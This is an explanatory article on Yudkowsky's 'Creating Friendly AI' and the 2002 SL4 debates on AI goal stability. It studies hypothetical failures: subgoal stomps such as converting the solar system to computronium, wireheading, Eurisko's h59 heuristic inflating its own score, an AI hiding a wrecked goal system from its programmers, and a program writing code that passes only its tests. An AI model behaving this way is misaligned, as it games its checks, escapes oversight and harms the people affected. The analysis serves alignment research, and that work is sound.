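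A self-improving AI would have many subgoals that concerned its own parts, such as making a piece of code more efficient. This does not make the AI selfish in the human sense. Yudkowsky compared it to his relationship with his computer, which was involved in many of his subgoals but which he did not value for its own sake. On his account, an AI built on this plan could work on itself all day without having anything at the centre of its goals that corresponded to a human "I".

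### Cleanly causal systems and why Friendliness does not overrule

Yudkowsky called the strict version of this design a *cleanly causal goal system*. It contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. Subgoals are beliefs, and desirability is only what he called "leads-to-supergoal-ness". If the AI stops believing that improving the code will help people, it has no remaining reason to improve it. A less strict system might instead store "improve the code" as a separate item with its own weight, which someone would have to adjust whenever circumstances changed.

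Yudkowsky wrote that Friendliness does not overrule other goals. It could overrule a goal only if that goal had some force of its own, as a robot's drive to survive does under Asimov's laws of robotics. The robot must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with protecting or obeying humans, so the drive is always there and the higher laws restrain it. In a cleanly causal system, an activity that does nothing for Friendliness has no desirability, so there is nothing to overrule.

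The difference would matter most in a system that added up weights. If an AI valued self-improvement for itself, a large enough gain in self-improvement could outweigh a small loss of Friendliness, even if Friendliness had a thousand times the weight. Under Yudkowsky's design, a gain in self-improvement would count only through its expected benefit to people, so it could not outweigh Friendliness in this way. The AI could still accept harm to people now in exchange for greater benefits to people later. Both sides of that trade would be measured in Friendliness, so deriving self-improvement from Friendliness would not prevent it. Yudkowsky knew that this reasoning might make readers nervous because it seemed to let ends justify means, and he referred them to a separate set of safeguards, the ethical injunctions. The AI should keep these prohibitions even when breaking them looked justified,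 because an apparent justification was more likely to be a mistake.

The clean design also bears on a puzzle Yudkowsky posed in September 2000, in which an AI becomes skilled at chess and programming but knows very little about Friendliness. In a clean system, how much the AI knows about a task does not affect how much the task matters. A person who has spent thirty years learning to repair typewriters may become attached to them, but the AI would value typewriters only if it predicted that they would benefit humans. Yudkowsky admitted that complexity might force a real system to depart from the clean version. He thought the resulting mistakes would be temporary as long as the AI treated the clean version as the standard for correcting itself.

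Yudkowsky claimed, as a challenge, that a cleanly Friendly system could do anything that a system based on association could do, and that it would never need significantly more computation. In a footnote, he wrote that a well-designed AI would lose at most 1 per cent of its speed. He had no working system of either kind to compare, so the figure was a guess.

### How the AI finds out which subgoals work

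A young AI might not know that curiosity leads to discoveries, and so might have no reason to be curious. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers tell it this. He called such a statement a *programmer affirmation* and wanted the AI to treat it as evidence, weighing it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information.

In the example in *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI begins by thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity is useful in 10,000, and the programmers say so in 9,000 of these. Curiosity is useless in the other 90,000, and the programmers mistakenly call it useful in only 9. If the AI hears them say that curiosity is useful, it must be in one of these 9,009 worlds, and in 9,000 of them the statement is true. Its confidence therefore rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The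 increase is this large mainly because the programmers so rarely make a false statement, so the method depends on their honesty. If they exaggerated, and one in five of the statements they called 99 per cent certain turned out to be wrong, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80 per cent. Over time the AI could also test the statement through its own experience, and then it would no longer need the programmers' word.

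The AI must also learn from failure, which people do partly through pain and disappointment. Yudkowsky argued that in a causal goal system, much of this learning would follow from Bayes' theorem, because every action the AI takes for a purpose implies a prediction that the action will work. If the action fails, the AI has evidence against the belief that made it seem worthwhile. He called this *Bayesian reinforcement*.

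Creating Friendly AI gives the example of an AI left alone during a thunderstorm. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, and it wants to make a loud noise, which it values at 100. It notices that flashes of light are often followed by noise, and that brighter flashes are followed by louder noise that comes sooner. It is 80 per cent confident that the light causes the noise, and thinks that if so, a flash will produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. Flashing the monitor is therefore worth about 0.80 × 0.95 × 100, or 76. After subtracting 1 for making the flash, and allowing for a 1 per cent chance that real lightning will strike anyway, the AI values flashing at 74.24 more than doing nothing. It flashes the monitor but hears no noise.

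In 100 possible worlds, the belief is true in 80 and false in 20. If it is true, a noise should follow in 76 of the 80 worlds and fail to follow in the other 4. The silence rules out the 76, which leaves 4 worlds where the belief is true and 20 where it is false. The AI's confidence falls from 80 per cent to 4 in 24, or about 17 per cent. Another flash is still worth trying, but after a second silence the AI gives up:

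| Failed flashes | Confidence that light causes the noise | Advantage of flashing again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| 2 | 1.0% | −0.07 |

The subgoal of flashing the monitor disappears without any special feeling of frustration, and the AI's desire for a noise does not change. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI whose desires spread by association. That AI would come to like flashes because they accompanied the noise it liked, and it would keep flashing its monitor without caring that it never heard anything.

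This readiness to give up could be a problem for curiosity, which usually leads nowhere. Yudkowsky had told Emlyn in 2000 that curiosity needed no drive of its own, and he now had to explain why an AI would not abandon it after a few fruitless attempts. He proposed telling the AI in advance that curiosity succeeds rarely, perhaps once in a thousand tries, but that the benefit is very large when it does. Each failure is then almost exactly what the AI expected and barely lowers its confidence. If the AI starts out 98 per cent confident in this claim, its confidence falls only to 97 per cent after 416 failures in a row, to 90 per cent after 1,694 and to 10 per cent after 6,086. Yudkowsky concluded that a subgoal could be as persistent as a human drive.

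Yudkowsky was less careful about a related claim. He thought that an AI could judge a series of attempts by asking whether the first was worthwhile on its own, but he wrote that he couldn't be bothered to prove it. The claim holds if the AI wants one success and then stops, because each failure makes the next attempt less attractive. It fails if the AI can keep using a successful method. Suppose a method has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and each use takes 1 unit of resources and returns 5 if the method is sound. One attempt loses 0.5 on average. But if the AI can use the method a hundred times, it is well worth trying once, because a success would show that the other ninety-nine uses were worthwhile too. Curiosity is often like this, since its discoveries can go on being useful. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's shortcut would explore too little, although the fuller calculation, which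 adds up all the consequences of an action, would still give the right answer.

### What the scheme assumes

The derivation depends on accurate predictions. An AI with false beliefs may pursue harmful subgoals while remaining fully devoted to Friendliness, just as the mind with the burning sponge was devoted to getting it wet. Yudkowsky considered such errors among the least frightening failures, because an AI that still wanted to be Friendly would want to correct them. This is less reassuring when a mistake cannot be undone, or when the AI improves itself and has to predict whether a more intelligent future version will still be Friendly. If that prediction is wrong, the resulting AI may no longer want to correct the mistake.

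Yudkowsky also doubted that any real mind could follow the mathematics exactly. He held that any form of thought simple enough to write as a formula was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He expected a working AI to be messier, with local rules of thumb and plans that changed from moment to moment, and to treat the formula as a standard to approximate. The argument that subgoals have no value of their own is strongest for the ideal system. For an actual machine, it depends on how closely the machine approximates the formula, which he had no way to measure.

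The other major assumption is that all value comes from one source. The general formula allows several supergoals, each with its own weight, and self-improvement could then draw value from all of them. But it would be harder to judge whether a change was good, because it might serve one supergoal and damage another. Yudkowsky avoided this by making Friendliness the only supergoal. He had no natural example of such a mind. He thought that no single level of the human mind contained its supergoals, since they could be a person's stated philosophy, emotions, or pain and pleasure, and he called this arrangement a "godawful mess". He saw it as an accident of evolution that an engineer need not repeat.

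Goertzel (2002) summarised Yudkowsky's plan fairly, including the idea that the AI would keep itself alive because this would help it to be more Friendly later, but he objected that "Friendliness to humans" was too specific to be a mind's top goal. In his own theory, the higher parts of a mind are more abstract and control the more specific parts below them, so an AI might value life in general and derive the value of human life from that. He predicted that an AI with the order reversed would rearrange its values as it modified itself. He also believed that in real minds the basic values draw some of their strength from the values derived from them, which a causal goal system does not allow.

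Goertzel acknowledged that his theory of mind was only a hypothesis. His argument about abstraction is not very strong against Yudkowsky's design, because a causal system ranks goals by which lead to which, and a specific end can have very general means. People work for money, which is useful for almost anything, to buy particular things. Goertzel's point about strength flowing upward is more serious. If a long-practised subgoal could make the AI value something new for its own sake, its supergoal would change with experience, and so would every subgoal derived from it.

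Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should be uncertain about what its supergoal, Friendliness, consists of, and should pass this uncertainty down to its subgoals. If it were only 60 per cent sure that Friendliness included protecting people's privacy, it would give correspondingly less weight to the subgoals that served privacy. He warned that attaching probabilities to supergoals would achieve nothing by itself, because a system could treat the probabilities merely as weights and behave exactly like one with several fixed supergoals. The AI had to regard its current idea of Friendliness as a possibly mistaken description of something outside itself, and to treat what the programmers told it as evidence about that thing.

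## When a subgoal overrides its parent goal

In a cleanly causal goal system, a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what, so it has no independent force with which to override its parent goal. People who heard about Friendly AI still kept asking what would happen if one did. Yudkowsky's examples of such a subgoal stomp ranged from putting on one's shoes before one's socks to an AI that turns all the matter in the universe into computing hardware because someone asked it to solve the Riemann Hypothesis.

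### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In the usual version of the second story, the AI goes no further than the solar system, converting the planets and everyone on them into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. Yudkowsky recalled hearing the story, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, whose Goldbach example of 2000 has the same structure. Yudkowsky thought this scenario could come about in two ways.

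In the first case, the AI is Friendly. It works on the problem because a person asked it to, and granting people's requests is one of the ways it helps them. Destroying the solar system would kill the people it wants to help, probably including the one who asked. This is a mistake by the AI's own standards, like the shoes and socks. It can happen only if the AI fails to foresee the result, perhaps because it spends too little computation on the consequences or doesn't know enough to predict that people would object.

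In the second case, the programmers make solving the Riemann Hypothesis the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want a solution for their own reasons, including having someone to report it to, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If they give the AI the goal without those reasons, it has nothing to keep it from killing people to reach a solution.

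Only the first case fits his definition, in which a subgoal stomps on a supergoal. In the second, as in the Goldbach example, the AI has reasoned correctly from a badly chosen supergoal, and the goal it defeats is one the programmers had in mind but never gave it. The two faults need different remedies. A more intelligent AI would be less likely to make the first mistake, but it would be more dangerous in the second case because it would be better at acquiring matter.

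Yudkowsky's account of convergent subgoals supports this reading. A few pages after the Riemann story, he wrote that certain subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and will appear even if nobody designs them. The most obvious is becoming more effective. Another is turning all the matter in the solar system into computronium or into machinery for acting on the world. He expected this from any ordinary supergoal that could be fulfilled slightly better with more computing or physical power. Suppose an AI with one data centre has a 99.9 per cent chance of solving its problem, and using the rest of the solar system would raise that to 99.91. If its goals give no value to the planets as they are, the extra hundredth of a percentage point is enough reason to convert them.

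He recognised exceptions. An AI whose supergoal is to shut itself down will not try to survive, and an AI whose goal can be fulfilled once and for all has no reason to go on existing afterwards. Solving a mathematical problem may be such a goal, but that would not protect anyone, since the AI would want the computing power before it had the answer. He also insisted that a convergent subgoal has no "magical power" to override Friendliness, because an AI that values people would see their destruction as a loss. On his account, an AI would normally cause the catastrophe unless its supergoal was Friendliness.

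The same fault can do harm on a much smaller scale. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller whose programmers have made free-flowing traffic good in itself and congestion bad in itself. The controller might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would do so because nothing in its goals made running people over bad, not because it had weighed human life against traffic and chosen traffic. This controller cannot improve itself and will never be more than a traffic controller, so the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

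### The exchange with John Marlow

On 30 April 2001, twelve days after the first version of *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, Yudkowsky answered a message from John Marlow in the thread "Singurapture" with "Why, look, it's a subgoal stomping on a supergoal." Marlow agreed, and explained that he had been making a point humorously. He wrote that the only way to get rid of some problems was to get rid of people, because "We're buggy."

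Yudkowsky asked Marlow to follow the links to the relevant passages. He said Marlow had just reinvented the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, and that it was "not a plausible failure of Friendliness for the class of architectures" in the document. Marlow replied that he had read the passages and that Yudkowsky was "sooo serious".

Whether Yudkowsky or Marlow was right depends on the AI's supergoal. If the supergoal is to help people with their problems, a world without people would not achieve it, and Yudkowsky was right to call the idea a mistake. If the supergoal is to reduce the number of problems in the world, Marlow's joke is a sound deduction. Yudkowsky's reply covered only AIs built to his plan, not those that other people might build.

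Marlow also thought that the word "supergoal" by itself implied precedence over subgoals. In a cleanly causal system the supergoal has nothing to overrule, but only while the system works as designed. It is harder to say whether an AI that can rewrite itself would keep to the design, and Yudkowsky answers this mainly with an argument about punching.

### The retaliation argument

A person who is punched in the nose will probably punch back or have to resist the urge. Yudkowsky asked what a young AI would do. It might first think of not standing in the same place next time. If it knew more about people, it would realise that the attacker would aim for its nose wherever it stood, and would start to wonder what the attacker wanted. It might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would seem strange to an AI starting from scratch, because another punch appears only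 to cause another injury.

Retaliation can still be useful, since people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. An AI that learned this could adopt retaliation as a subgoal. Yudkowsky did not want a Friendly AI to retaliate, and pointed out that a crowd would probably demand the destruction of any machine that did. He chose retaliation as his example because readers could easily recognise it as a human habit, but he meant the argument to apply to any behaviour that is sometimes useful.

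The worry was that the AI would find hitting back useful and turn it into an instinct or an independent goal, which would then operate even when it did harm. Humans have such an instinct for good reasons. Genes cannot store an explanation of why hitting back works, so the reaction itself had to evolve. Human neurons also fire only about 200 times a second, too slowly for a person to work through the reasoning before the next punch lands.

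A computer running at two billion steps a second can go back over a familiar chain of reasons each time it needs to, and most of its response time will go into moving its arms or thinking of something to say. Yudkowsky guessed that a built-in instinct to retaliate would be faster by 0.01 per cent, or perhaps 1 per cent, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when it would have decided not to if it had reasoned it through. The AI would use its current supergoals to decide whether to add the instinct, so it would almost certainly refuse.

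He gave no figure for the loss, but an example can illustrate the comparison. Suppose hard-wiring a response saves 0.01 units of value each time, and the hard-wired response is wrong once in a thousand times. If a wrong response loses 100 units, the average loss is 0.1 units, ten times the saving. If it loses only 5, the average loss is 0.005 units and the AI should accept the change. An AI could therefore sensibly hard-wire many harmless habits. The argument against hard-wiring applies to dangerous habits, and it gets stronger as the danger increases.

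This was his answer to people who objected that an instinct was still more efficient, even if only slightly. They worried about the instinct because it would do terrible things in the wrong circumstances, and a Friendly AI would refuse it for the same reason.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between reflexes and goals with an imaginary species of adding machine that thrives by reaching the number 67. Evolution gives it separate reflexes, such as adding 5 to 62 and 4 to 63. An observer might conclude that the machine wants to reach 67, until it meets 61 and adds 8 to get 69. If 68 later becomes the best number, the reflexes have to change one at a time, whereas a machine that knew its target and could subtract would only need a new target. An AI that turned its subgoals into reflexes would be replacing a goal-directed mind with a reflexive one.

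The 1 per cent estimate holds only if the AI checks its reasons once, at the start of an action. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that an extra step can become "very noticeable indeed" when a program repeats it many times in a loop. An AI would therefore gain the most from hard-wiring the decisions it makes thousands of times a second, which are also the decisions it would examine least.

### Wireheading and Eurisko

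A related objection is that every mind must really be pursuing its own signal of success. In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", people put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains, a practice he called wireheading. An AI might do the equivalent by changing the part of itself that records when it has reached a goal. Yudkowsky described the extreme case of an AI that consumes whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers in its "pleasure counter".

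He gave three replies. First, the indicator could be an ordinary thought that a goal has been achieved, rather than an automatic device like human pleasure. Second, a mind that inevitably confused the indicator with success should also confuse its belief about the indicator with the indicator itself, and it was unclear where this would end. Third, the AI would judge possible futures by its present supergoals, so if it imagined a future in which its counter was enormous and nobody had been helped, it would react with "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!"

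The first two replies are not very strong. A thought can be wrong as easily as a counter can, and a confusion that might go on forever can still begin. The third repeats the retaliation argument, which works if the AI chooses between predicted states of the world. But a designer could build an AI that chooses whichever action it expects to produce the highest reading. For that AI the reading is the supergoal, so it would correctly infer that it should increase the reading without limit, as in the second version of the Riemann story.

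Yudkowsky's one real case was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It consisted largely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could modify one another, and each had a score called its Worth. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, h59, quickly reached a Worth near the maximum of 999. Lenat's team found that whenever another rule produced a promising conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could also change any safeguard in the code, so the team finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

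Another of Eurisko's heuristics called for deleting all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

Yudkowsky thought sealing off the goal system would work for a young AI but not permanently, since a self-improving AI must eventually be able to improve its goal system too. He proposed that the programmers tell the AI that changes to its goals were likely to be disastrous. The AI would then treat any change that explicitly referred to the goal system as suspect, and would leave the system alone until it could predict the results well. But h59 only edited a list of discoverers, so a check for explicit references to the goal system might not have caught it.

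Yudkowsky also answered a subtler worry, that a subgoal might inflate its own score. Suppose an AI thinks a subgoal has a 90 per cent chance of leading to its parent goal. If the AI recorded the figure as 100 per cent, it would give the subgoal more time and resources, so the subgoal might seem to have a motive for raising the figure. Yudkowsky replied that subgoals "do not have independent decisive power". The AI as a whole decides, and it would see that overrating one subgoal takes resources from the others.

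This is true of the AI he proposed, but not of Eurisko, whose rules could act separately and affect their own scores. A program made up of many such parts may need safeguards against cheating by its parts that a single decision-maker would not need.

### Mistakes that the AI does not foresee

The retaliation argument depends on the AI being able to predict what a change will do. Yudkowsky knew that a young AI often could not. He gave the example of dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window. A person sees at once that this needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, but a computer might be far worse at recognising which actions are dangerous. However much it cared about people, it would miss the pedestrian below if it spent too little time on the decision.

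He therefore wanted several layers of checking. The AI would look for problems while making a plan and again when the plan was complete. Before acting, it would ask whether the action could have large or irreversible effects, and if so, it would examine those effects much more carefully. Even a crude test, such as measuring how many grams of matter an action would affect, would show that converting the solar system deserved a great deal of thought.

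Such a test could miss a large effect made up of many small ones. Yudkowsky called this "autonomic blindness". An AI might never decide to clear the same bit in every unit of its memory, but a million tiny decisions could each clear that bit throughout one small block. He thought that any AI capable of harming people would probably have solved this problem. In case it had not, he suggested using programs to watch for unexpected patterns among small decisions, or making the AI take its actions in the outside world one at a time.

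The order in which he expected mistakes to appear also reassured him. Researchers would see about a hundred innocent errors before one that made the AI act against people's interests, several dozen serious crashes before an error that destroyed its Friendliness, and several dozen obvious cases of that before one that escaped notice. The AI would learn from each error and make fewer as it became more intelligent. It could also wait weeks or years before doing anything risky, which people competing with one another often cannot do.

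The estimate assumes that serious mistakes are rare among many mistakes, so the common ones give warning. A single design fault might give no such warning. A laboratory AI that cannot affect much matter will never convert a planet, whatever its goals are, so its clean record is weak evidence against this danger. Yudkowsky described his own "Nightmare Scenario", in which a young AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its goal system. The programmers miss it, and by the time the effects appear, the AI is clever enough to hide them. He suggested better error detection and a goal system that is harder to wreck, but could not rule the scenario out.

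### Habits and selection

Some critics expected subgoals to take over through repetition. An AI that often pursued a subgoal would collect shortcuts for it, and these might keep operating when the subgoal no longer made sense. This resembles the September 2000 puzzle about skills that build up around subgoals. Yudkowsky noticed that people usually chose examples such as survival, which humans already value for other reasons, so he made up a case that would not appeal to human instincts. A programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53, for eight weeks. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen" because it has formed a habit of starting with "six".

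The AI has made an error that it would want to correct, and nobody would conclude that it valued the number six for its own sake. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would regard harmful habits of any kind in the same way. It could record why it adopted each shortcut and drop the shortcut when the reason no longer applied. It could also predict which habits would cause trouble and avoid forming them. He made an exception for habits in how the AI changed its own goals. These could be catastrophic, because the AI's standard for recognising the error might change as well.

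He was more impatient with people who asked whether an AI might find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness and put it first. He thought they were imagining pulses of pleasure that strengthened thoughts about curiosity until they took over. That made sense for a human brain, but in his design the success of a line of thought had no effect on what counted as a supergoal. He wrote that the "strength" of a thought might not make sense outside neural networks, and that positive feedback should not be able to wipe out whole systems of thought the way it could in a neural network.

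He did not know that neural networks would become the main way of building AI. Large language models are neural networks, and their developers train them by strengthening whatever produces a better score. His reply to the curiosity question is therefore little reassurance about the systems people now build, although this does not mean they must replace their goals.

In discussing evolution, Yudkowsky described how a subgoal could outlast its parent goal. He considered a project that copies an AI many times, randomly changes the copies and keeps those that play chess best. At first, the AI might want to win because winning served some larger purpose. The chess results would be the same without that purpose, and a simpler mind would be more efficient, so after enough generations only "Win at chess" would remain. Even an AI that wanted to win in order to reproduce would end up wanting only to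 win.

In this evolutionary scenario, a subgoal becomes a supergoal, and the retaliation argument cannot prevent it because the AI has no say in the changes. The parent goal survives only if losing it lowers the AI's score. Yudkowsky suggested protecting the goal system from random changes and testing the copies in many different situations, some of which would reveal a loss of Friendliness. The AIs could also inspect each mutation before allowing it. His main advice was not to use evolution at all, and he wrote that the Singularity Institute had no plans to do so.

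### Injunctions

Since an AI might not foresee a mistake, Yudkowsky also wanted to give it rules, which he called injunctions. A mild example is the habit of leaving early for the airport. *Ethical injunctions* are stricter and allow no exceptions, since an apparent reason to make an exception is probably mistaken. His main example was that the AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI expects the programmers to panic when they discover what it is thinking, they probably have good reason to panic.

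The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose an AI would be right to break a rule nine times out of ten, gaining 1 unit each time, but would lose 100 units the tenth time. Breaking the rule all ten times would leave it 91 units worse off, so it should follow the rule even though it is usually right about the exceptions.

An injunction would only give an AI information about consequences that it could not yet work out, and the AI would follow it because it wanted the result that the injunction protected. A person on a diet needs a firm rule to resist a biscuit, and a rule without exceptions is easier to keep than one with a few. An AI would feel no such temptation, so making the injunction unconditional would not make it stronger.

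Injunctions therefore protect against mistakes much better than against a changed supergoal. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that had stopped being Friendly might not care about them, and that one still Friendly enough to obey them might not need them. He thought their main value was that an AI that was still Friendly could help its programmers watch for signs that a later version of itself had gone wrong.

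The rules also had to end at some point, since a mature AI might know better than its programmers. But a young AI that decides it is mature enough to ignore a rule is probably mistaken. Yudkowsky proposed letting the AI set the rules aside once it was far more intelligent than humans, with a healthy margin for error. He thought this was probably safe because an AI would not flatter itself as people do. But the AI would still have to estimate its own intelligence roughly correctly, and an overestimate could remove the safeguard too early.

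### Later uses of the term

The LessWrong wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* (GreaterWrong copy, last edited in September 2020) divides this failure into two types. In the first, an AI starts with the right supergoals, but a bug turns one of its subgoals into a supergoal. A human example is someone who wants to be rich in order to live well but, after years of hard work, cares only about the money. In the second, the designer gives the AI the wrong supergoal from the start. For example, a designer who wants people to be happy might tell an AI to maximise the number of smiles, and the AI might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

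The wiki's two types do not quite match the two causes in the 2001 document. The second type is Yudkowsky's second cause. He discussed the first type separately and mostly thought a well-designed AI would avoid it. His own first cause, in which the AI still has the right supergoal but fails to look far enough ahead, fits neither of the wiki's types.

| What goes wrong | The AI's supergoal | Yudkowsky (2001) | GreaterWrong (2020) |
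| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI overlooks a consequence | Right, and unchanged | First cause of a stomp | Not included |
| A subgoal becomes valued for itself | Right at first, then replaced | Possible through habits or blind selection | First type |
| The designer installs a means as an end | Wrong from the start | Second cause of a stomp | Second type |

The entry also equates the term with "goal displacement", in which people come to value a means as an end. This describes the man who comes to love money but not the AI that destroys the solar system by oversight, since that AI has not come to value anything new.

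Alex_Altair's *Subgoal Stomp* became more careful about the first type over its revisions, according to the entry's history on the Alignment Forum. An early version said that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not let its goals shift, because any change would make the original goals less likely to succeed, though a bug might allow the shift. Editors later changed "any" to "most". The claim that the AI would prevent the shift is Yudkowsky's argument about retaliation, and the remark about bugs covers cases where an AI changes without choosing to.

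The entry's other examples are about institutions and evolution. A software manager pays a bonus for each bug that her staff find and fix, so the testers and developers cooperate to produce many easy bugs. This earns them the bonus but does not improve the software. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting health, status and the satisfaction of their curiosity. The editors warn that evolution is not an agent. It never had a goal that humans could betray, so the comparison is only with an optimising process whose products do not share its target.

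The bonus and evolution examples correspond to two problems that researchers now discuss in AI training. In *reward hacking*, a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as h59 did. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Both can occur without a well-designed goal system breaking down. Goal misgeneralisation is close to the chess case, where the tests cannot distinguish the larger purpose from the narrower one.

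It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Suppose developers train a program to write good code by rewarding it whenever its code passes their tests, and then find that it has written code that works only on those tests. It may now value passing tests for its own sake. It may want to write good code and wrongly believe that passing the tests is enough. Or it may have learned a set of reflexes, like the adding machine, with no goal behind them. One way to find out is to tell the program that the tests are faulty and watch what it does. If it wanted good code, it should stop relying on them, as the mind that wanted a wet sponge would stop using fire once it learned that fire does not make things wet.

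## SL4 debates on goal stability in 2002

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* argued that a Friendly AI would refuse any change it could foresee threatening its Friendliness. In 2002 Ben Goertzel, who had endorsed the document, argued on SL4 that the AI might still lose its supergoal through small changes that nobody intended. Yudkowsky worried more about the opposite danger, because he thought a simple goal system would hold on to its goals so firmly that nobody could ever correct them.

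### Friendliness in Novamente

Novamente was Goertzel's successor to Webmind. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) told SL4 on 28 February that the finished system would be a real AI, and a seed AI able to start a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in intelligence through self-modification. His team had a fairly complete mathematical design in an unpublished 300-page manuscript.

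Yudkowsky asked for a description of the system's goals. Goertzel found this hard to write without describing everything else, but he added a short section on Friendly AI to the manuscript. He posted the first draft on 8 March in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002).

Novamente's goals were nodes in a large network of nodes and links. One of them, MaximizeFriendliness, was close to Yudkowsky's supergoal. Novamente had no built-in goal hierarchy, but Goertzel thought designers could raise MaximizeFriendliness above the other goals in two ways. They would constantly feed it activation, which is roughly a node's influence on what the system does next. They would also encourage the system to form links from its other goals to MaximizeFriendliness, so that it kept trying to represent them as subgoals of being Friendly.

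Goertzel called the result an approximation of Yudkowsky's hierarchy. In Yudkowsky's design, a goal that stops serving Friendliness loses all its value. In Novamente, such a goal would keep its own node, which could draw activation from elsewhere. Friendliness would remain the top goal only as long as the settings stayed the same, and a system that could rewrite its own code might change them.

### How Friendliness might drift

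Goertzel thought Friendliness might not last even with those settings in place. His argument has four steps:

1. The AI modifies itself with the aim of staying Friendly, and relies on its own understanding of Friendliness to do so.
2. At some point it will almost inevitably make a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly.
3. The next time it modifies itself, it will aim at this less accurate idea of Friendliness.
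4. Over many modifications, its idea of Friendliness may therefore become more and more mistaken.

Goertzel asked how likely successive modifications were to damage an AI's judgement, but gave no figure. The answer depends on how the risk changes as the AI improves. If each modification has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing damage, the AI has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand modifications undamaged. If the first modification has a 1 per cent chance of doing damage, and the AI's growing intelligence halves the risk each time, its chance of never being damaged is about 98 per cent. Goertzel took Yudkowsky to expect something like the second case, and said his own intuition was "not so clear". Neither of them could measure the risk.

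The argument also assumes that the AI doesn't repair the error. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to regard its idea of Friendliness as possibly mistaken. Such an AI might look for evidence that its judgement had slipped, and if the slip was small, it might still judge well enough to correct it. Goertzel's third step leaves out this possibility because it treats the AI's current idea of Friendliness as the goal itself.

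In a second version of the argument, which did not depend on errors, Goertzel suggested that the AI's idea of Friendliness might change a little with each modification. He thought it would be very difficult to prevent this by giving the AI another goal of never letting that idea change substantially, because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from the others. After a major rewrite, the Friendliness node might look exactly the same while the nodes and links around it had changed. Similarly, a club can keep the same rule about respectable dress for a century while its members' idea of respectable dress changes completely. He allowed that a superhuman AI might find a way to preserve the meaning, but by then the meaning might already have drifted.

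He therefore thought that regular contact with people might be the only way to keep the AI's idea of Friendliness close to a human one. People tend to share the concepts of those they often deal with, so an AI living among Friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human-like notion. He added that this was not a "demonstrable panacea". His evidence came from humans, who have similar brains and think at similar speeds, whereas a mind a million times faster would experience nearly two years between messages arriving a minute apart. People could also gradually adopt the AI's idea of Friendliness.

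Contact with people would have to begin before the AI could rewrite itself. In a June 2002 thread about seed AI, Goertzel predicted that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically change its own source code. He expected it to pick up ways of thinking by solving problems with people, much as a mathematics student learns strategies by reading other people's proofs. His correspondent expected an AI to understand code long before human language, because it "lives right next to source code". It might then redesign itself before it had learned from anyone what Friendliness meant. Goertzel replied that programming takes much more advanced reasoning than ordinary conversation. Large language models have since developed in an order closer to the one Goertzel predicted, learning from vast amounts of human writing before they could do much to improve their own design.

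Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered the March post directly, but the two men argued about drift in May.

### The "supergoal stability" thread

Goertzel joined the thread after it had begun, and Yudkowsky quoted his message in a reply on 3 May 2002. Goertzel compared self-modifying goal systems to the weather. He argued that they are complex nonlinear dynamical systems, in which a tiny difference can grow into a large one, and that people's intuitions about their stability are very likely to be wrong. He concluded that serious study would have to wait until there were AIs to experiment on.

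This conclusion applies equally to predictions of drift and of stability. A system can also be unpredictable in detail and still stay within limits. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in London on a particular day next July, but it will not be minus twenty. A goal system might likewise change in unpredictable ways and remain Friendly throughout.

Goertzel was less cautious in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, an essay he wrote the same month. He said that no existing theory could estimate the chance that Yudkowsky's safeguard would fail, but that his own intuition put it "extremely high". By the reasoning of his weather comparison, that intuition deserves little trust. In March, he had informally defined the three terms in the title of *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* and noted that nobody had yet calculated or proved anything with the mathematical versions of the definitions (Goertzel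 2002). He returned to the problem six years later in a paper on "goal drift". He told readers of his blog that he had found new ways to think about the question but had neither answered it nor proved anything (Goertzel 2008).

Yudkowsky rejected the first premise. He argued that such an AI makes choices that push its development in a particular direction. In his view, anyone who saw only random drift would overlook the forces working against it, and so would not know how to build them. He thought that if the builders succeeded, even an observer with a surface understanding should see "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself", and that if the observer saw a complex nonlinear dynamic instead, the builders had failed.

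He also criticised analogies in general, borrowing a notation for metaphors from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. He thought that creating a Friendly AI was more like working out one's own philosophy of life than like commanding a person or building a tool, but that the builders could not rely even on this comparison, because it would lead them to expect behaviour that does not appear automatically. People respond to moral arguments, for example, but an AI will do so only if its builders make it do so.

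An AI that makes choices is still a dynamical system, though Yudkowsky was right that a forecast of its behavior will be badly wrong if it leaves out those choices. But in March Goertzel had in effect suggested that the standard guiding the AI's choices might itself go wrong, in which case careful choices would lead to the wrong outcome. Yudkowsky's reply does not show that the AI would notice such an error.

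### Which values would last

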